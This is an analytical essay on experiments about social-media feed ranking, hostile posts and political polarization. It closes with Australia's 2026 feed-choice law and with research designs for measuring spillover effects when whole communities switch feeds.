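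A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to a language model. For every political post, the model counted how many of eight attitudes the text expressed, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team classed posts that expressed at least four as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the team changed anything.

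The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group on X's unaltered ranked feed. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table shows differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

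| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people, including controls) | More hostile posts (529 people, including controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment, 0–100 | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same question, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed, 0–100 | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

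Sadness changed in the same directions as anger, but neither emotion differed significantly in the survey after the experiment. The team compares the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. But it asked only about the other party, so it measured half of the gap in warmth between the two sides.

Both intervals for warmth after the experiment almost reach zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because if hostile posts had no effect, there would be only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of two separate experiments both producing results at least this large in the predicted directions. Participants are also unlikely to have produced the results by guessing what the researchers wanted, since about three quarters of them noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X.

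The team surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the effects persist.

### Why this result differs from the earlier nulls

Earlier experiments with chronological feeds found no effect on affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues argue that these interventions are "more diffuse in their impact" because they alter the whole feed rather than just the posts most likely to polarize people. On this account, the many other changes to the feed obscure the effect of a small change in hostile content.

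That is plausible but does not settle the matter. In Milli and colleagues' data from February 2023, the ranked feed had about three more hostile posts per hundred than the chronological feed. The increase in Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment was slightly smaller, from roughly 11 to 13 per hundred. If that increase makes people noticeably colder after a week, seven weeks on the ranked feed should have done so too, but Gauthier and colleagues found no such change.

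The two definitions of hostility differ, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Gauthier and colleagues' index also included party loyalty, which may respond less, and they did not require participants to have political feeds. Alternatively, the effect of extra hostile posts may be much smaller than 2.48 degrees, since the interval includes much smaller values.

The effects in the two experiments are also hard to reconcile with the number of posts changed. Removing about ten hostile posts in every hundred warmed people's feelings by about two degrees, while adding two or three cooled them by slightly more. The added posts all came from the reader's own side, which may have strengthened their effect, but chance could also produce this pattern.

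Even this experiment changed more than one thing. Political posts made up 32% of feeds at the start, and a third of them were hostile. If other posts moved up to fill the gaps, removing the hostile ones would have cut political content to about 25%. Some of the warming could therefore come from seeing less politics of any kind.

The results do not show whether X's own ranking polarizes people, because every group started from the ranked feed and none had a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that X already promotes hostile posts, because political posts drew more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder ones, so the data give a reason to expect more political posts in a ranked feed, but no reason to expect the ranking to favor hostile ones.

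### Five alternative rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers' extension altered the desktop feeds of US users on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives.

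Two of the alternatives reordered posts and comments. One moved up those showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, on topics suited to the user, bringing news to as much as 15% of the feed.

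Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Part of the change in Stray and colleagues' experiment came from participants cooling towards their own party, so they warmed towards the other by less than 1.5 degrees, even after months of treatment.

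The result is statistically significant only at the 5% level, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the outcomes had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The team found significant effects on three of the ten. Estimates for all five rankings also showed less polarization, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

The ranking that added news is the most relevant to the debate over ranked and chronological feeds, because it isolates the effect of the amount of news, which differs between them. On its own, it reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, which is some evidence that more news in a feed can reduce hostility between the parties. However, the team chose the outlets for credibility and balance, whereas a chronological feed shows whatever outlets a person follows. People did not become measurably better informed,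 and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.068 SD).

Reordering posts to favour constructive ones had no significant effect on polarization. The version that also demoted insults and outrage reduced it by 0.042 SD, but the two versions did not differ significantly. This fits Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile posts affect polarization, but does not confirm it.

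Across all five rankings, people spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X and less time on Facebook and Reddit. X's ranking in late 2024 therefore probably did not maximize the time people spent on the site, at least on a computer. As in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, nobody had a chronological feed, so the study cannot show how much polarization the usual rankings cause.

### Choosing which outlets to follow

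The accounts a person follows determine all of a chronological feed and part of a ranked one. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested whether Facebook users would follow different news outlets if presented with the choice. They did not change Facebook's algorithm. More than 3,000 US users took part for five weeks between January and April 2025.

Of the participants, 28% said they usually searched for the news pages they followed. The other 72% followed a page because someone had shared its content or Facebook had recommended it. On average, the outlets they followed were more partisan and less reliable than the mix they said they wanted. Participants judged the slant of their outlets fairly well (a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings) but judged reliability poorly (0.19).

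About a week into the study, the team randomly assigned people to several groups. Three groups saw a page that let them follow or unfollow outlets with one click. The page listed 12 popular outlets they did not follow, spread across the political spectrum, and up to 12 they already followed. One of these groups also saw ratings of the outlets' slant, and another saw NewsGuard's reliability ratings. A fourth group saw the reliability ratings without the one-click page, and a control group saw neither.

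| What people saw | Partisan slant of followed outlets | Reliability of followed outlets |
|---|---|---|
| One-click page | Lower | No significant change |
| One-click page and slant ratings | Lower | No significant change |
| One-click page and reliability ratings | Lower | Higher, by 0.21 SD |
| Reliability ratings only | No significant change | No significant change |

Slant fell by an average of 0.24 SD across the three groups with the one-click page. Information about slant added little, probably because people already knew roughly where their outlets stood. Information about reliability helped, but only when people could act on it immediately. People who saw the one-click page without ratings had added an average of 1.90 outlets by the end of the study, compared with 0.09 for those who saw reliability ratings without the page.

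The team averaged the slants of each person's outlets, so liberal and conservative outlets cancelled out, and the average could fall without people choosing more moderate outlets. The share of outlets from the other side more than tripled, while average extremity did not fall significantly. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that news in X's ranked feed came from less extreme outlets.

The changes were still there four weeks later, and people had unfollowed only 5% of the outlets they had added. Among those who let the team track their browsing, following an outlet more than doubled the chance of visiting its website in the next month, raising it by about 11 percentage points.

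The one-click page left out unreliable outlets, but this alone does not seem to explain the gain in reliability, because random choices from the list would, if anything, have lowered it. To test whether participants were trying to please the researchers, the team gave another group the page and the reliability ratings, but told them that the researchers could no longer see which outlets they followed. When these participants later restored the researchers' access, the outlets they followed had also become more reliable. Their gain was slightly smaller than the original group's, but the difference was not significant.

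The main lesson for experiments that switch people between feeds is that a chronological baseline may not reflect what people would choose to follow now. Gauthier and colleagues had already found that X's ranked feed influences whom people follow. The Facebook users' answers suggest that many follows were not deliberate choices, so the extreme outlets in someone's chronological feed may be ones they followed years ago and would drop if asked.

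Braghieri and colleagues did not record what Facebook showed people, so their experiment cannot establish whether Facebook's ranking favours partisan or unreliable outlets among those a person follows. They also did not test for changes in political opinions, because the study was too small to detect them reliably.

### Posts that clash with users' values

Epstein and colleagues' 2024 study compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 X users and found that ranking tended to promote values users did not share. The researchers did not change anyone's feed or randomize users, so the study is observational rather than experimental, as Ziv Epstein said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

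The study examines only which posts from followed accounts the ranked feed promotes. Posts from accounts users don't follow therefore cannot affect the result, but excluding them leaves out a large part of the ranked feed.

The team estimated how strongly each of 19 basic values from a standard psychological list was associated with promotion to the ranked feed. Posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules or the security of society were more likely to appear there, while posts about caring for others or protecting nature were less likely.

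The team measured conflict by correlating two rankings of the values, one by their importance to the user and one by how much the feed promoted them. If a user ranked caring first, nature second, tradition third and obedience to rules last, a feed that promoted them in the reverse order would give a correlation of −1. The average was −0.15, a weak tendency towards conflict that was stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

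Participants noticed only part of this. Democrats thought the algorithm was almost unrelated to their values (0.03), and Republicans thought it slightly matched theirs (0.16).

### Replies and the difference by party

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the algorithm learns from people's replies to posts they dislike. The table shows how closely the values in posts matched users' own for each type of reaction.

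| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The reply figures come from only about 65 replies, too few to establish a difference between the parties. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data suggest the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up 93% of recorded reactions.

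The party difference could also arise without any learning from individual replies. If X promoted tradition and obedience to rules to everyone, its feed would clash more with the values of people who care most about equality or nature, who are probably more often Democrats. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most reactions across X also fitted Republicans' values better, which could tilt everyone's feed toward those values.

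*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) provides some support for this second explanation. In the audit, X's ranked feed contained more right-leaning content than the chronological feed for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The researchers considered this more consistent with a general increase in right-leaning content than with matching content to each user's politics. But both explanations could be true, and only an experiment that changes the weight on replies could separate them.

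X did not respond to 404 Media, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied on X. Bier confirmed that angry replies had caused people to see more "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger) and said the prediction of replies was the largest source of ragebait. According to Bier, X had addressed this the month before by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

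This is stronger support for the role of replies than the 65 in the study, because X can test changes to its formula on millions of people. It does not explain the difference between Democrats and Republicans, and outsiders cannot check the size of the reduction without X's data. If Bier is right, the feed Epstein and colleagues studied in 2024 gave angry replies more influence than X's feed did by August 2026.

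## What switching individual users can and cannot show

Experiments that switch people between feeds estimate the effect, over weeks or months, of changing consenting users' feeds while almost everyone else's stay the same. Changing every user's feed at once could have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect.

Write Y(own feed, others' feeds) for one person's outcome, such as the number of angry posts that person sees in a week. The experiments estimate

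Y(chronological, ranked) − Y(ranked, ranked)

while a platform-wide switch would have the effect

Y(chronological, chronological) − Y(ranked, ranked).

The two effects differ by Y(chronological, chronological) − Y(chronological, ranked). This is the effect, on someone who already has a chronological feed, of everyone else getting one too. Statisticians call this a spillover effect. The 2020 Facebook experiment had one participant for roughly every 9,000 US users, so nearly all of the participants' friends kept the ranked feed. Members of Twitter's control group also mostly followed people with ranked feeds. Nobody in either study used a platform on which everyone had a chronological feed.

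### When everyone's feed changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's ranked feed has 24 angry posts in every 100. Of every 100 posts in her chronological feed, the accounts she follows wrote 60 and reposted 40. Many of the reposts are angry because the people she follows find them in their own ranked feeds.

| Who switches to the chronological feed | Angry posts among the 60 originals | Angry posts among the 40 reposts | Total | Change from 24 |
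|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only she does | 6 | 10 | 16 | −8 |
| Everyone, and authors write as before | 6 | 6 | 12 | −12 |
| Everyone, and authors learn to write fewer angry posts | 3 | 4 | 7 | −17 |

An experiment would measure the drop of 8, less than half the eventual drop of 17.

Authors could also adapt in a way that makes chronological feeds worse. Each new post starts at the top of a chronological feed, which rewards posting often. A newspaper that posts 72 links a day might double its output if all its readers had chronological feeds. For a reader whose feed otherwise contains 100 posts a day from friends, the newspaper's share would rise from 42% to 59%. If an angry partisan site did the same, a platform-wide switch could leave people with more angry posts than an experiment predicted.

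Small changes in reposting can also greatly change how many people see a post. Suppose 1,000 people see a post at first, and every 100 viewers bring in another 80 by reposting it. The post reaches 1,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5,000 people. If everyone reposts a quarter less, every 100 viewers bring in only 60 more, and the audience halves to 2,500. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook users with the chronological feed reshared less, but they were too few to affect how far posts spread.

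Facebook's emergency measures that year changed the feed for everyone, so Bagchi and colleagues' before-and-after comparison includes any effects users had on one another. Guess and colleagues' experiment leaves out most of these effects.

### What authors learn to post

The example's last row depends on authors changing what they write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this is a neglected effect of ranking. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and authors learn what spreads and post more of it. This gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed.

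If authors change what they post in order to rank higher, experiments that switch individual users between feeds can find little effect on users' beliefs even when ranking does serious harm. For example, if these changes added five misleading posts per 100 to both feeds, comparing the feeds would not reveal the increase, because both groups read the same authors.

Clementson's article is a commentary rather than a new experiment, and the evidence supports some steps of its argument better than others. The studies of Twitter and X support the first step, since they found that ranking gave activists more exposure and news outlets less.

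There is also evidence that people change what they post in response to rewards. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and reposts for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. European political parties told the company that they had moved towards more negative posts after the change, according to internal Facebook documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021. However, the parties were describing their own behaviour and had a reason to blame the algorithm for it.

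Munger goes further and argues that audience feedback's influence on the people who produce posts is "by far the largest effect" of social media. This prediction comes from a model of supply and demand, and none of the feed experiments measured that influence.

None of this establishes that ranking increases the supply of false claims. Outrage isn't the same as misinformation, and authors get likes on a chronological feed as well. The argument holds only if ranking adds to the rewards audiences already give. It could do so by showing posts that get early reactions to more people. If a calm post gets 10 likes and an angry one gets 20 on a chronological feed, ranking might bring the angry one 60, giving it six times as many likes as the calm one instead of twice as many. Nobody has measured in a randomized experiment how large this extra reward is in practice or how much authors respond to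 it.

Creators can also influence politics separately from the algorithm. In the podcast episode *What’s Influencing Politics Online?* (2026), DiResta, Lubin and colleagues treat platforms' algorithms and the creators people trust as two layers of influence. Switching someone's feed changes which creators they see but hardly affects how those creators behave.

### Duration, participants and phones

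Participants spent one week on each feed in Wang and colleagues' experiment, about seven weeks in Gauthier and colleagues', and three months in the one on Facebook and Instagram. Even three months is probably too short to learn how people would adapt to a permanent change. After a year with a chronological feed, people might unfollow a newspaper that posts 72 times a day, which would shrink the increase in news that the experiments found.

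Most participants also knew they were in a study, and many were paid. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on the assigned feed, which makes sense for measuring the feed's effect. But some of them would otherwise have gone back to their old feed, so the experiment can't show how many users would keep a chronological feed if they were free to leave.

All the experiments that measured opinions recruited people in the United States. Their questions about warmth towards Democrats and Republicans have no exact equivalent in countries with several large parties. Twitter's own study of seven countries found that the effect of ranking on exposure also varies between countries.

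The browser extensions also covered only computers, so these experiments don't show what happens on phones. Sessions in phone apps may be shorter, and notifications can take people straight to a post. An advantage of working with Meta is that the company could change the feed in its own apps.

### How X has changed since 2023

The experiments also tested algorithms that have since changed. In January 2026, X published code for a new system behind the "For You" tab. Its ranking model uses the design of Grok, the language model made by xAI, which bought X in 2025. According to X's documentation, the new system has almost none of the hand-written rules of the 2023 version.

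The published ranking model works from identifiers for posts and authors and from the user's past reactions, so its use of Grok's design does not mean that a chatbot reads each post and judges its quality. The model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or share a post, spend time on it, or block its author, among other actions. The software then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as in 2023. X withheld the weights this time, so outsiders can no longer calculate how much a reply counts compared with a like.

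In November 2025, X also began using Grok to sort the "Following" tab by default, while keeping newest-first order as a setting. A researcher who now tells people to use "Following" may therefore be comparing two ranked feeds, one with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and one without. Researchers repeating the 2023 experiments would also have to tell people to choose newest-first order, and check that they had.

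These changes cast more doubt on some of the 2023 findings than on others. The ranked feed showed fewer news links than the chronological feed under several versions of the algorithm between 2020 and 2023, so it may well still do so, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In October 2025, X began testing a way to open links that keeps the like and reply buttons on screen, because readers of linked articles often forgot to react to the post. If the change leads more readers to react, posts with links should rank higher than they used to.

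The extra anger that Milli and colleagues found is also less certain now, because X says it has reduced the influence of angry replies. Wang and colleagues' finding of milder news sources comes from one small experiment in late 2023, so it is a poor guide to the present feed. The 2026 audit with AI agents gives more recent support for the rightward tilt, though no one has repeated the test of political opinions on the new system. The 2023 results still show that a ranked feed can shift opinions, but we would need a new experiment to know whether X's does so today.

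### Australia's feed-choice law

Governments are considering changes to feeds without waiting for that evidence. On 8 September 2026, Australia's government released a draft online safety law, the Digital Duty of Care, and a plan to give people more control over their feeds. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as a switch to chronological defaults, but the official version requires less than that.

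In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could keep personalised recommendations or choose to see posts from the friends and creators they follow. The announcement does not require newest-first order, so a platform might offer a following-only feed and still rank it by predicted engagement, as X now does by default in its "Following" tab.

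The government took comments on the draft for two weeks, until 22 September, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The law firm Mallesons pointed out that the draft did not directly address the feed choice. The government apparently planned to introduce that choice through the minister's power to require "user empowerment tools".

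Parliament passed an amended bill on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. Companies that breach the duty of care could be fined up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

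Feeds did not change on the day of Australia's online safety vote. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care. The infrastructure department is consulting on rules for which services must offer a choice of feed and how the controls will work.

### The case for and against

The Australian government's main argument is about autonomy. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the feed "should be their choice, not big tech’s choice", according to a transcript published by the Department of Infrastructure. A lasting setting would also give people more lasting control than many following-only tabs do, because an app can offer such a tab and still open on recommendations every time.

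A second argument is that recommendations can spread harmful content. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review behind the law found this and concluded that a duty of care would help counter companies' incentive to maximise engagement. But the office's summary does not list feed choice among the measures it covers, so its estimate that the reforms would cost Australian businesses an extra A$1.4 million a year is little help in judging what feed choice would cost.

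Some critics want the law to go further. In April, the Australian Greens introduced a bill to make ranked feeds opt-in (*Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails*, 2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also preferred an opt-in system. Defaults probably matter a great deal. X already had both ranked and chronological tabs in 2023, and about three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using the ranked one when the study began.

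Sinclair Davidson argued in the *Australian Financial Review* that the existing tabs make the reform redundant. First Principles Policy replied in *Duty of choice* (2026) that such tabs offer only a crude choice and leave users without real control over how platforms select posts. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, likewise argued that reform should not stop at chronological feeds. It suggested supporting open networks in which the company that hosts people's connections need not also control the ranking.

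Platforms object to feeds without algorithms for commercial reasons. Hutchinson notes that Meta and others have repeatedly said people claim to prefer these feeds but engage less when they get one. Lower engagement is bad for advertising revenue, though some users may want to spend less time on social media.

The most heated objections concern free speech. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* warned that the draft gave politicians too much power over lawful speech, and the US ambassador said that vague definitions of harm would push companies towards censorship. These objections mostly apply to the duty to prevent harm, since a rule that lets people choose a following-only feed doesn't require a platform to remove any posts.

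### What the experiments say about the Australian plan

| Possible effect of choosing a following-only feed | Closest evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on the platform | People with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 | They spent some of the time saved on TikTok and YouTube |
| Fewer hostile posts | Less incivility on Facebook and less hostility on Twitter | Platforms might still rank posts from followed accounts |
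| More news | More news links in Twitter's and X's chronological feeds | Depends on whom people follow and how the posts are ordered |
| More content from untrustworthy sources | A large relative increase on Facebook in 2020 | Emergency measures probably exaggerated it |
| Different political opinions | No significant change when existing users of X's ranked feed switched it off | New users might respond differently |
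| Protection for teenagers | None, because the participants were adults | The experiments did not test it |

The experiments removed engagement ranking and posts from strangers at the same time. This is a serious limitation because the results can't show what happens when a platform removes only the posts from strangers. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking tended to promote posts that clashed with users' values, even among posts from accounts they followed. A ranked following-only feed might therefore keep some of the hostility that a chronological one avoids.

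Australia's draft law is not mainly aimed at political effects. A UTS analysis (2026) of the draft found little to suggest that the duty of care would cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity. The experiments' findings on turnout also have limited relevance in Australia, where voting is compulsory.

How useful the experiments are as a guide depends on how many people choose the new feed. If 10% of users choose it, they will be in much the same position as the participants, because nearly everyone else on the platform will still have recommendations. People who write posts would have little reason to write differently for a tenth of their audience. If each of those users spent 10 minutes less a day on the platform, average use across the platform would fall by only one minute a day.

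Under the opt-in default that the Greens proposed, perhaps 70% or 80% of people would have a following-only feed. Spillovers would then matter much more, so the existing experiments would be a weaker guide to the policy's effects.

### Randomizing communities

A platform could measure spillovers by changing the feed for whole communities. It would first divide Australian accounts into groups whose members mostly follow one another. It would then make the following-only feed the default for a randomly chosen half of the groups, while letting anyone switch back. Randomizing only the notification would be less useful, because the communities would hardly differ if few people responded.

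The platform could separate the effect of people's own feeds from the effect of everyone else's by varying the share of people who get the new default. A random 90% of people would get it in half the communities, and a random 10% in the other half. The table uses the earlier invented example, with the simplifying assumptions that people keep their default and that the 10% minority in each community makes no difference.

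| Angry posts per 100 | Most others have a ranked feed | Most others have a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Person has a ranked feed | 24 | 20 |
| Person has a chronological feed | 16 | 12 |

The figure drops by 8 down the first column, which is what an ordinary experiment would find. It drops by 4 across the top row for people whose own feed never changed, which is the spillover. The full drop, from the top left to the bottom right, is 12.

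A test that randomizes whole communities needs far more people than one that randomizes individuals, because members of a community resemble one another. Suppose there are 200 communities of 5,000 people, half of them with the new default, and 1% of the variation in opinions is between communities. The million participants would then give only about as much precision as 1,000,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.01), or roughly 19,600, independent people. The 95% confidence interval for a difference in opinions would extend about 0.028 SD either way. That is precise enough to detect an effect like the 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues found, but surveying so many people would require a platform's cooperation.

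The transition year would also allow a staggered rollout. If 50 randomly chosen communities out of the 200 got the new default every three months, researchers could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. The last group would switch after nine months, leaving no comparison group. If authors take two years to change their habits, the rollout would miss most of that effect.

Both designs would understate spillovers that cross community boundaries. Australians follow many people in other countries, who have little reason to change what they post because of a new default in Brisbane. State politicians and local newspapers are more promising to study, since their readers are mostly Australian. Researchers could record whether politicians and newspapers with many followers in the early communities start posting more often, add more links or become less hostile before those with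 many followers in the later communities do.

Comparing Australia with New Zealand before and after the law would avoid dividing up communities, but only one country would have changed. Australia would also have introduced the rest of the duty of care at about the same time, so almost any part of the law could have caused a difference between the two countries.

The most direct test of Clementson's argument would be to randomize authors. A platform could stop using predicted engagement to rank posts by a random half of several thousand consenting authors, while giving those posts the same average reach as before. After six months, independent raters who did not know which group an author was in could compare the two groups' posts for accuracy and anger. Readers' feeds would hardly change, so any difference would have to come from what the authors had learned.
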